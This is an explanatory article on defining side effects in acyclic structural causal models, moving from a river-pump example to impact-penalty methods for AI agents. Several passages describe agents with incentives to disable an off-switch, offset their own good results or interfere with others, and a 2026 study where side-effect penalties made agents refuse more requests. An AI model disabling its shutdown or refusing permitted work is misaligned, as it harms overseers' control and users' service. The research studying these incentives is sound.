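# Side effects in acyclic structural causal models: how the effects of an action reach variables it was not meant to change

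## How an acyclic causal model represents an action and its effects

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of some part of the world. Each quantity of interest is a variable, and each variable has a function that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such models to work out what an action would bring about, including unwanted effects. For example, a pump that waters a field also lowers the river, which can affect the fish. Loosely, a side effect is any change that an action causes but that was not the action's purpose. Writers on causal models have tried to make this definition exact in several different ways, but they trace an action's consequences in the same way.

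*Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) traces structural causal models to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who combined equations with diagrams in the 1920s. Wright would write the severity of a symptom as y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. This equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which could be read as saying that symptoms influence diseases, so Wright also drew an arrow from x to y to show the direction of influence. Structural causal models, whose basic elements Pearl introduced in the mid-1990s, keep the arrows and allow functions of any shape.

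### The parts of the model

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, state the definition in a standard form, following Pearl. A structural causal model consists of

- exogenous variables, the outside factors whose own causes the model does not describe;
- endogenous variables, whose values the model does account for;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which takes the values of its direct causes and returns its value;
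- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

The exogenous variables are the model's only source of randomness. Once their values are set, the functions determine the values of all the other variables.

Take a farmer with a pump that draws water from a river. Every variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

- R: it rains. Exogenous, with probability 0.3.
- H: the day is hot. Exogenous, with probability 0.5, independent of R.
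- A: the pump runs.
- G = max(A, R): the crop grows if it gets water from the pump or from the sky.
- L = A × (1 − R): the river is low if the pump runs and no rain refills it.
- D = L × H: fish die if the river is low and the day is hot.

The pump also has a function, which describes how the farmer ordinarily decides whether to run it. We can leave this function unspecified for now, because the effects of pumping do not depend on it.

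The graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the function for the second. Here A and R each have an arrow to G and an arrow to L, and L and H each have an arrow to D. No variable can be reached from itself by following arrows, so the graph is acyclic. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø restrict *Unintended Consequences* (2026) to acyclic models, as they say the literature generally does. In an acyclic model, there is always an order in which to compute the variables. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) describes taking the values of the exogenous variables and solving for the rest in causal order. Each setting of the weather and the pump then has exactly one outcome, which is not guaranteed in a model with feedback.

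The variables you can reach from A by following arrows are its descendants, or downstream variables: the crop, the river level and the fish. Rain and heat are not among them. Pearl points out that the assumptions in such a diagram lie mainly in the missing arrows. An arrow allows for an influence, which may be small, whereas a missing arrow rules one out. The river graph has no arrow from L to G, so a low river never hurts the crop, and none from A to H, so pumping never changes the weather. These gaps are the first concern when looking for side effects, because a missing arrow can hide a side effect altogether, while an unnecessary one only adds some calculation.

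### Intervening

An action enters the model as an intervention, written do(A=a), which replaces the function for A with the constant a and leaves every other function unchanged. Whatever used to determine whether the pump runs no longer does, so any arrows into A disappear. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting model a submodel. The operation assumes that the functions are autonomous, meaning that one can change without changing the others. For example, fish respond to warm shallow water in the same way whether the farmer started the pump out of habit, on a neighbour's advice or by the toss of a coin.

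The consequences then follow in causal order. Under do(A=0), the crop depends on rain alone, so P(G=1) = 0.3. The river is never low and no fish die. Under do(A=1), the crop always grows. The river is low whenever it does not rain, which has probability 0.7. Fish die when it is also hot, so the probability that they die is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. There are only four combinations of weather, so the whole model fits in a small table.

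| Weather | Probability | Pump off | Pump on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, cool | 0.35 | crop fails, fish live | crop grows, river low, fish live |
| Dry, hot | 0.35 | crop fails, fish live | crop grows, river low, fish die |
| Rainy, cool | 0.15 | crop grows, fish live | crop grows, fish live |
| Rainy, hot | 0.15 | crop grows, fish live | crop grows, fish live |

The total effect of an action on a variable is the difference the intervention makes to it, along all paths together, in comparison with a stated alternative intervention. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) introduces the term by way of the do-operator, and Pearl gives the usual measure, an average difference:

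E(Y | do(A=1)) − E(Y | do(A=0)).

For a variable that is 0 or 1, the average is the probability that it is 1. Running the pump therefore has a total effect of 0.7 on the crop and 0.35 on the death of fish. Pearl also mentions the ratio of the two averages as a measure, but computing it for the fish would require dividing by zero.

Which changes count as effects of an action depends on the stated alternative. Suppose the alternative to constant pumping is the rule "run the pump on dry days only", instead of leaving the pump off. This rule is a soft intervention, which Everitt and colleagues define as replacing a variable's function with another function. Here, it sets A to 1 − R. Under the rule, the crop still always grows, the river is low on exactly the dry days, and fish die with probability 0.35. Compared with the rule, constant pumping has no effect on anything downstream, because it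 only adds pumping on rainy days, when pumping does nothing. The fish deaths are therefore an effect of constant pumping relative to leaving the pump off, but not relative to the rule.

A model can also represent interventions on two variables at once. Say the district releases water from a reservoir upstream to keep the river high, which adds do(L=0) to do(A=1). The function for L is now the constant 0, so D = 0 × H = 0 and no fish die. The crop still grows every day, because the pump waters it directly and the river level has no arrow into G. Since the pump kills no fish when L is held at 0, its entire effect on the fish passes through the river level.

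An intervention cannot affect the causes of the variable it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. Someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, which sets the height of the flame regardless of the gas supply and the igniter. The meat cooks differently, but the knob position and the gas level do not change. Similarly, releasing water from the reservoir does not affect whether the pump runs.

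### Observing is not intervening

Someone without a model might try to learn the pump's effects from the farm's records. Suppose the farmer has pumped on every dry day and no other days. Then the function left blank above is A = 1 − R.

In the records, the pump then ran only on dry days, half of which were hot, so P(D=1 | A=1) = 0.5. On days without pumping, it rained and no fish died. The crop grew every day, from the pump or from the rain, so its growth did not differ between days with and without pumping. Taken at face value, these records would mean that the pump does nothing for the crop and kills fish on half the days it runs. The true effects are 0.7 for the crop and 0.35 for the fish.

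P(D=1 | A=1) is the risk to the fish on days when the pump ran for its usual reason, dry weather. P(D=1 | do(A=1)) is the risk across all days, including rainy ones, if the pump is switched on regardless of the weather. The figure of 0.5 was calculated correctly, and it also gives the effect of pumping on dry days, when pumping raises the risk from zero to one half. It is wrong only as a measure of the effect of pumping in general.

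The farm records show no association between pump and crop despite a large effect. Records can also show a strong association where there is no effect, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot feel it. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine (each has probability 0.9 with the deficiency and 0.1 without), but bananas have no effect on migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. If she instead sets her banana eating by intervention, the probability is 0.26 whether or not she eats one.

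With the right information, the action's effect can sometimes be calculated from the records. For acyclic models whose exogenous variables are independent, Pearl's method is to split the data by the direct causes of the action, find the probability of the outcome among the cases in each group where the action was taken, and average these probabilities, weighting each by its group's share of the population. In symbols, P(y | do(a)) is the sum over t of P(y | t, a) P(t), where t runs over the values of those direct causes. For the pump, the only direct cause is rain.

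A less consistent farmer might pump on 90% of dry days and 10% of rainy ones, regardless of heat. Comparing days with and without pumping in the raw records now gives effects of about 0.48 on the fish and 0.21 on the crop, both still wrong. The correct effects come from comparing dry and rainy days separately, then averaging the results by how often each kind of day occurs. With the pump on, fish die on half of the dry days and none of the rainy ones, so the effect on the fish is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35. Without pumping, the crop fails on every dry day, and the same averaging gives an effect of 0.7.

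The formula cannot be used for the original, perfectly regular farmer, because it requires outcomes from rainy days with the pump on and dry days with the pump off, and there were no such days. It also requires that someone recorded the rainfall and knew that rainfall decided the pumping. This is an instance of Pearl's rule that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test.

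### What would have happened on one particular day

An intervention gives probabilities over all possible days, while a counterfactual is about one particular day. It is the value a variable would have had that day if the action had been different and the outside factors the same. Pearl defines it as the solution of the modified model with the exogenous variables at their actual values. Some of those values are usually unknown, so the calculation has to begin by inferring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction.

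Suppose that on Tuesday the pump ran and the fish died. Would they have died without the pump?

*Abduction* uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables. Fish die only if the river is low and the day is hot, so H = 1. The river is low only if there was no rain, so R = 0. In this case the evidence leaves no uncertainty.

*Action* replaces the function for A by the constant 0.

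*Prediction* runs the functions again with R = 0 and H = 1. The result is L = 0, D = 0 and G = 0, so the fish would have lived but the crop would have failed.

The crop's chance of survival shows how this differs from an ordinary intervention. Under do(A=0), the crop survives with probability 0.3, because it rains on some days. On that Tuesday it would have had no chance with A=0, because we know from the dead fish that the day was dry.

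Often the evidence does not settle whether it rained. Suppose that on Wednesday the pump ran and the fish lived, and that this farmer runs the pump whatever the weather. Fish survive the pump with probability 0.65, and rain accounts for 0.3 of that, so the probability that it rained on Wednesday is 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. That is also the probability that the crop would have grown without the pump. If the farmer instead pumps only on dry days, the running pump shows that Wednesday was dry, so the crop would certainly have failed without it. The function for A can therefore matter to a counterfactual, even though it plays no part in the effects of an intervention.

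The order of intervention and observation also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two questions about a patient who has not recovered from a disease. If a doctor gave her a drug by intervention and then saw no recovery, the probability that she recovered under the drug is trivially zero. If we know only that she did not recover, the probability that she would have recovered with the drug is not trivial to determine. Her failure to recover is evidence that she went untreated and that her immune system is weak, and both affect the answer.

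Counterfactuals require more knowledge than interventions do. No one can both treat and not treat the same patient, so even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactuals unsettled. The encyclopedia gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Among people like Ted, the rate of lung cancer is 11% with exposure and 6% without. These rates don't determine the probability that Ted would have escaped cancer without the asbestos. If 6% of people get lung cancer regardless and another 5% get it only if exposed, the probability is 5/11, or about 0.45. But if 11% get it only if exposed and a different 6% get it only if *not* exposed, Ted would certainly have escaped it. The second possibility is medically odd, but it produces the same rates, so comparing rates can't exclude it. Without further assumptions, the probability can lie anywhere from about 0.45 to 1.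 This problem doesn't arise in the river model, because the example stipulates the functions.

### Adding someone who decides

So far the pump has been a variable like any other. Everitt and colleagues use a structural causal influence model to study the incentives of AI systems trained to maximise some objective. This is a structural causal model in which some variables are an agent's decisions and some are its utilities. Arrows into a decision mark what the agent can observe before choosing. Utility variables take numerical values and have no arrows out of them. Every variable has a function except the decisions, whose functions the agent picks.

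The agent chooses a policy, which is a function that turns its observations, and optionally some private randomness, into a choice. Once the policy is fixed, the model is an ordinary structural causal model, and everything above applies to it. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utilities. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together affect the clicks, which are the algorithm's utility. Its designers want the clicks but do not want the algorithm to get them by manipulating the user's opinions.

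The river becomes such a model with two additions. First, the farmer looks at the sky before deciding whether to pump, which adds an arrow from R to A. Second, a utility U equals the value of the crop minus a small cost of pumping: U = G − 0.1 × A. (Everitt and colleagues give every endogenous variable its own independent exogenous variable, so in their notation rain and heat would be endogenous variables that copy their exogenous ones. The numbers stay the same.) Never pumping has an expected utility of 0.3, always pumping has 0.9, and pumping only on dry days has 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93, the highest possible. The habit that spoiled the farm's records was therefore an optimal policy, so sensible decision-makers will often leave records with the same defect.

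There is no path of arrows from D to U, so the farmer's best policy would be the same if the fish were far hardier or if they all died whenever the river ran low.

Halpern and colleagues define an action as an intervention together with a set of variables that the agent observes afterwards. One endogenous variable serves as the agent's utility. The agent is unsure which causal model is true, and revises its beliefs based on what it observes.

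### Which changes are the side effects?

Given a model, one can list everything downstream of the pump and quantify each effect. The crop gains 0.7, the river is low on 70% of days, and the fish die on 35%. The functions do not identify the crop as the purpose and the dead fish as an accident. A poacher who wanted only dead fish would use the same pump, with the same graph and numbers. A utility variable helps because it represents what the agent stands to gain, but it does not fully determine what counts as a side effect. On dry, cool days the river runs low and no fish die, and it is not obvious whether a low river that harms nobody should count as one.

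A side effect can also be a change in the variable the action was meant to change, so side effects can't be defined as the changes in all the other variables. Halpern and colleagues open with the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras to reduce the number of cobras in a city. People began to breed cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with many more than before.

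There are four main proposals for deciding which of an action's effects count as side effects. The first compares the world with what it would have been under a default action, often doing nothing, and counts any difference that the task did not call for. The second is based on the agent's reasons for acting and counts the effects the agent did not intend. The third classifies effects by causal path, so a change in the same variable can be acceptable through one chain of arrows and objectionable through another. The fourth counts a downstream change only if it leaves someone worse off.

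## Side effects as any change from what would have happened otherwise

The farmer's utility in the river example leaves out the fish. The farmer could add a term for them, then one for the reeds and one for the neighbour's well, but would never know whether the list was complete.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes the same difficulty for an AI system told to cure someone's cancer. Killing the patient would also destroy the cancer cells, so the designer adds "and don't kill anyone". The system might then imprison people, so the designer has to add another clause, and a more powerful system needs more clauses. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

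The broadest definition counts as a side effect every difference from the default that the task did not call for. The designer has to describe the task and the default, but does not have to list the other things that might be affected, such as the fish. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this the "do nothing else" part of the problem.

The definition also errs in the safer direction. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that designers can correct a faulty objective once they see a robot misbehave, but this will not repair factory equipment the robot has already broken. If the robot avoids all large changes its task does not require, the designers can usually still fix the mistake.

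### Task reward minus distance

Most formulas for this idea come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which policy earns the most reward. They share one form:

task reward − β × distance(world under do(A=a), world under do(A=a₀)).

Here a₀ is the default action and β sets how heavily changes count. Armstrong and Levinstein write it as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the weight on that penalty.

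In the river example, let the default be to leave the pump off, and let the distance be 1 for a low river plus 1 for dead fish. Pumping is then worth 0.9 − β on a dry, cool day and 0.9 − 2β on a dry, hot day, while leaving the pump off is worth 0. Suppose the farmer can see the temperature as well as the sky. If β is below 0.45, the farmer pumps on every dry day, as before. If β is between 0.45 and 0.9, the farmer pumps only on dry, cool days, and the fish live. If β is above 0.9, the farmer never pumps.

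This calculation exempts the crop, because growing it is the task. Published versions usually exempt nothing and rely on the reward to outweigh the penalty for necessary changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that could save a few seconds by walking through a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A suitable β makes the penalty large enough to deter the first robot from breaking the vase, but small enough that the second still makes the omelette.

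Finding a suitable β is harder when nobody knows the model. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the system does nothing, then lowering it until the system does something useful. They warn that a designer might take a million small steps with no effect, and that the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There might also be no safe range, since even the news that the system had done something could change the future.

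Armstrong and Levinstein's default is a world in which nobody succeeds in turning the AI system on. The signal that starts the system passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They compare the probabilities of various outcomes given that the signal got through with the probabilities given that it did not. They acknowledge in a footnote that this compares observations rather than interventions. But the two give the same answer if the gas, unlike the farmer's pump, shares no causes with the rest of the world.

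Every action changes the position of some atoms, so a measure of impact has to ignore trivial differences. "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Its impact measure, R, is the largest difference that turning the system on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. A system that took over the world would disturb many of these quantities. A system that made an undecided voter's breakfast might swing a close election, but nobody could have predicted which way, so the probabilities would barely change and R would be low.

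Comparing probabilities can also hide changes. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If an agent stopped the person whenever they would have knocked over the vase, but broke it itself in one in nine of the other cases, the probability of a broken vase would still be 10%, but the outcome would have changed in 20% of cases. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare each case with its own counterfactual, but say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

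### Three defaults for a vase on a conveyor belt

When an agent acts repeatedly, "what would have happened by default" has more than one meaning. The model has a copy of every variable for each time step, and the values of all the variables at one step make up the state. The baseline is the state that the agent compares with its own. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, using an example of a conveyor belt that carries a vase towards a drop.

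Suppose the vase, if left alone, falls and breaks at step 3 of a 20-step episode. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, which it can do at step 1. For simplicity, let the distance be 1 at every step where the vase is intact in one world and broken in the other.

If the penalty is for changes from the **starting state**, the agent receives no penalty for rescuing the vase, because the vase was intact at the start. The agent takes it off the belt and leaves it off, as it should. But an agent with no task would also take the vase off the belt, because letting it break would bring a penalty of β at every step from then on. If the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, this agent has a reason to take the sushi away, since the customer eating it would also be a change from the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

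The **inaction from the beginning** baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, where the vase is broken from step 3 onwards. The agent is penalised β at each of the remaining 18 steps if it keeps the rescued vase intact. It does better to collect its reward, put the vase back at step 2 and let it break at, say, step 5, for a total penalty of only 2β. This is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own good result to get back to the baseline.

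**Inaction at each step.** Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that is reset at every step to what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by putting it back. But if the agent puts a different vase onto the belt, it is never penalized. The vase is still intact at that step whether or not the agent acts, and by the time it breaks, the agent is doing nothing, so the breakage is part of the baseline.

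The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a model to simulate two futures, one with its latest action and one without it, and does nothing further in either. The vase on the belt breaks only in the future with the action, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase there.

| Baseline | Vase to rescue | Customer's sushi | Vase put onto the belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | agent keeps it safe | agent may take it | penalty |
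| Inaction from the beginning | agent puts it back | agent leaves it | penalty |
| Inaction at each step | agent keeps it safe | agent leaves it | no penalty |
| The same, with rollouts | agent keeps it safe | agent leaves it | penalty |

Krakovna and colleagues recommended the option in the last row in 2018, but by 2020 they had found a case where it fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. If the baseline is instead inaction from the beginning, the vase stays intact in the baseline, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

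Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, so an agent that never offsets will sometimes do damage it could have prevented. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that an agent should undo an effect that was only a by-product of the task, but not one that was the point of it. They return to inaction from the beginning as the baseline and change the reward instead. If the agent earns reward for every step at which the vase is safe, rather than once for lifting it, it loses reward by putting the vase back. The designer has to specify what the task is meant to achieve, but this is a much shorter list than one of everything the agent should leave alone.

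All versions of inaction share another weakness, which is that doing nothing can be harmful. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash. If the baseline at each moment is a crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no change, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but then the default depends on the task. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the default need not be good or safe, since its only purpose is to filter out events that the agent did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise treats these baselines as reference points for impact, not for how well an agent performs. This explains why a bad default can be acceptable, but the spilled coffee still does not count as a side effect. The causal model does not specify which default to use, and definitions based on causal paths or on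 harm will need one too.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest way to measure the distance is by whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. Let R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, be the largest average of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number between 0 and 1. R(x; y) equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The distance is 1 − R(current state; baseline state).

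This distance reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

**Relative reachability** looks at every state, not only the baseline. For a current state s and a baseline state s′, Krakovna and colleagues define it as

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x and |S| is the number of states. It is the average loss of reachability, and gains do not make up for losses.

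Suppose a room has two vases and γ is 1, so that delays don't matter. From the baseline, where both vases are intact, the agent can reach every state, since it can always break things. After breaking one vase, it can no longer reach the half of the states in which that vase is intact, so the distance is 0.5. After breaking both, it can no longer reach three quarters of the states, so the distance is 0.75. Breaking the second vase still adds to the distance, but half as much as breaking the first. After k broken vases the distance is 1 − 1/2^k, so in a room with a hundred vases the eleventh adds only about 0.0005.

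The 2018 experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a box blocked the way to the goal, and the agent could either push it down into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Either push made the starting state unreachable, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. The agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines when the distance was simple unreachability, but pushed it to the right when the distance was relative reachability.

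The results in the conveyor belt environments largely matched the theory. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability led the agent to take the sushi. With inaction from the beginning as the baseline, most versions of the penalty led it to put the rescued vase back. One exception was relative reachability with γ = 1. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so this version did not penalize the rescue, and the agent had no penalty to offset by putting the vase back.

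These results show that the bad incentives exist and that some designs avoid them, but they depended on information that a real designer would lack. For each penalty and each board, Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

**Attainable utility preservation**, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which need not include the right one. For each of them, Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent could collect if it took action a now and from then on pursued R_i as well as possible. The penalty is the sum of the changes in these quantities compared with doing nothing (∅):

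penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where the scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Spilling paint on a factory floor makes any goal that needs a clean floor harder to achieve, so it changes many of the penalty's terms.

Unlike relative reachability, this penalty covers gains as well as losses, to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects a shutdown could pursue almost any goal better if it disabled the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain.

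The rollouts matter here too. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step, with future rewards discounted by 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas it would be 250 if the comparison were with an actual shutdown.

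Turner and colleagues tested the method on five boards. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The full method got the best outcome on all five. Removing one element at a time showed what each was for:

- without rollouts, the agent disabled the off-switch;
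- with a penalty on losses only, it also disabled the off-switch;
- with inaction from the beginning as the baseline, it put the vase back;
- with the starting state as the baseline, it stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch.

Relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the vase, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and a penalty on gains. The auxiliary rewards in these tests were random, and as few as five were enough on the crate board. On such small boards, the same few events seem to affect most goals. It is unclear whether random goals would protect much in a larger world, and Turner and colleagues suggest using goals with some relevance to the task in more complex environments.

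**Future tasks** give a reason for caring about lost options, namely that somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues add a bonus to the task reward, proportional to

Σ F(i) V_i(s), with V_i(s) = E(γ^N),

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is i and N is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s. An agent that breaks the vase gives up the bonus for every task that needs a vase.

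The bonus alone encourages interference, because an agent that takes the customer's sushi can still do tasks that involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues define this incentive as present whenever, with no task reward, some policy earns a larger bonus than the default policy. In their smallest example, the world moves irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. With γ = 0.99, the agent has an incentive to prevent the move unless the next task is at least 100 times as likely to need the second state as the first.

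Their remedy is to imagine a second agent that has followed the default policy from the beginning and now attempts the same future task. The first agent gets the bonus only when both have finished, so V_i becomes E(γ^max(N, N′)), where N′ is the second agent's number of steps. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the second agent never completes any task involving it, so the first gains nothing by taking the sushi. Since max(N, N′) is never smaller than N′, no policy can earn a larger bonus than the default, which proves that the incentive to interfere is gone, at least in worlds without chance. In such worlds the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

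The table gives the average number of times per episode that agents interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect on the other boards. On the last two boards, agents had to collect coins without getting boxes stuck.

| Addition to the task reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
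| Future tasks, no default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, neural network estimate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent with a bonus for reversibility lost the bonus whatever it did and had no reason to avoid getting boxes stuck. The blanks are for a board with three boxes and three coins, where the exact calculation ran out of memory. The neural network could handle that board but left about one box stuck per episode.

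### The choice of variables

A penalty on "any change" still depends on someone's choice of which variables the model contains and how much each one counts. Suppose the river model records the water level at two bridges instead of one. Pumping on a dry, cool day now changes two variables and is worth 0.9 − 2β. A farmer with β at 0.6, who used to pump on those days, stops, even though nothing about the river or the fish has changed.

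Armstrong and Levinstein answer that with enough varied quantities, no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them, even if none were precisely defined. That is a fair answer for catastrophes, but it does not help decide between a low river and a failed crop, where the outcome depends on the weights. Designers also have to leave out some variables on purpose, such as the system's own electricity consumption, which would reveal at once that it was running.

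Reachability and attainable utility still depend on which variables the model includes, although nobody has to name the vase in the penalty. The states are combinations of variables, so a model without the vase has no states in which it is broken. Dividing by the scale in attainable utility preservation removes one arbitrary choice, because multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same number doesn't change the penalty. But multiplying just one of them by 100 makes that goal dominate. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting states by how much people value them and learning the weights from human feedback. This would make the penalty more sensible, but the penalty would no longer measure only change.

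### Changes that people want

The other main objection is that many changes outside the task are welcome. If pumping happened to refill a dry pond and save the frogs in it, the penalty would apply to the pond as it does to the low river. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a low-impact system that refuses to aim a laser that would deflect an asteroid. They propose using two systems, one for each coordinate of the target. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and its own answer would be harmless. This works only while neither system can find out that the other is running.

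A simpler response is to penalise only changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this, using inaction at each step as the baseline. The agent then needs a way to tell better from worse, which brings the definition close to one based on harm. Ignoring gains is also dangerous when the measure is the agent's own abilities, as Turner and colleagues' off-switch example shows. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalising gains prevents this but add that it can hinder desirable changes.

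Work on language-model agents gives some idea of how much useful behaviour a penalty on side effects can discourage. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of a team that is not present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer requests overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%), and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. This penalty applied only to harm, so a penalty on every change would probably have discouraged more help. *RLVP* (2026) tested penalties on the steps an agent takes rather than on distance from a default. Training on the penalty without any reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run.

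Passivity may be an acceptable drawback in an agent whose main job is to accept correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the attainable utility penalty as one term in such an agent's utility, alongside separate terms for other aims. It proves that the best policy always begins with a minimum-impact action, where impact is measured using auxiliary goals chosen by the designer.

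### Changes that cannot be freely undone

Researchers on language-model agents have mostly studied unwanted changes by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). Several proposals from 2026 would instead check whether anyone could undo an action before the agent takes it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can make up for at a cost, and those that nobody can. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, has people record a reversibility class for each tool an agent can use. A program can then classify an action from this record and the details of the request, without using a language model.

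Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the version closest to a causal model. This working paper from May 2026 is about insuring AI agents one action at a time. A contract designates certain external parts of the world, such as financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and messages to other people. An action a is *side-effect-bearing* if it meets two conditions:

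- the probabilities for the next state of at least one designated part differ between do(a) and doing nothing;
- the agent cannot reverse the change by itself, freely and at once, within limits of time and cost set by the contract.

Payments and sent emails qualify as side effects, but the agent's private reasoning does not. If the contract designates the river level, pumping on a dry day qualifies even when it is cool and no fish die, because the farmer can't refill the river without help. If it designates the crop, the crop's growth also qualifies, because the definition makes no exception for what the action was meant to achieve.

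Chen prices an action by comparing it with a "safe default" that has the same aim but commits to less, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The charge is the risk of loss under do(a) minus the risk under do(safe default), assuming the agent follows the same policy afterwards. It is never less than zero. The contract fixes the default in advance so the operator cannot pick the one that gives the smallest charge. Charges also depend on the running total of exposure, and Chen proves that splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't reduce the total charge. The proof holds only within one contractual unit, such as one company over one period, so an operator could still try to route payments through another company.

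The paper leaves experiments to a companion paper. Its definition is far easier to apply than relative reachability, since a program can check whether an action touches a ledger but cannot work out which states of the whole world remain reachable. However, someone has to list the designated parts, and an action that destroys something missing from the list receives no penalty.

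## Side effects as effects the agent did not intend

A penalty on differences from a default treats the farmer the same as the poacher who pumps only to kill fish, unless the designer has specified which change is the task. Under the second proposal, the agent's own reasons for acting determine the task, and any consequence that was not part of those reasons is a side effect, whether or not the agent foresaw it. The dead fish are then a side effect of the farmer's pumping, and the crop is a side effect of the poacher's.

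Defining side effects as unintended effects requires an account of what it is to intend an effect, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recalls that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems called attempting a formal definition "the road to hell". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes R. A. Duff's test of failure from the philosophy of law, under which an agent intends those effects whose absence would, in her own eyes, make the action a failure. The farmer would consider the pumping a failure if the crop died but not if the fish lived, so under this test the death of the fish is unintended.

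### Guaranteeing the outcome

A causal model allows a similar test that guarantees an effect instead of removing it, then checks whether the agent would still act. In the version given in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

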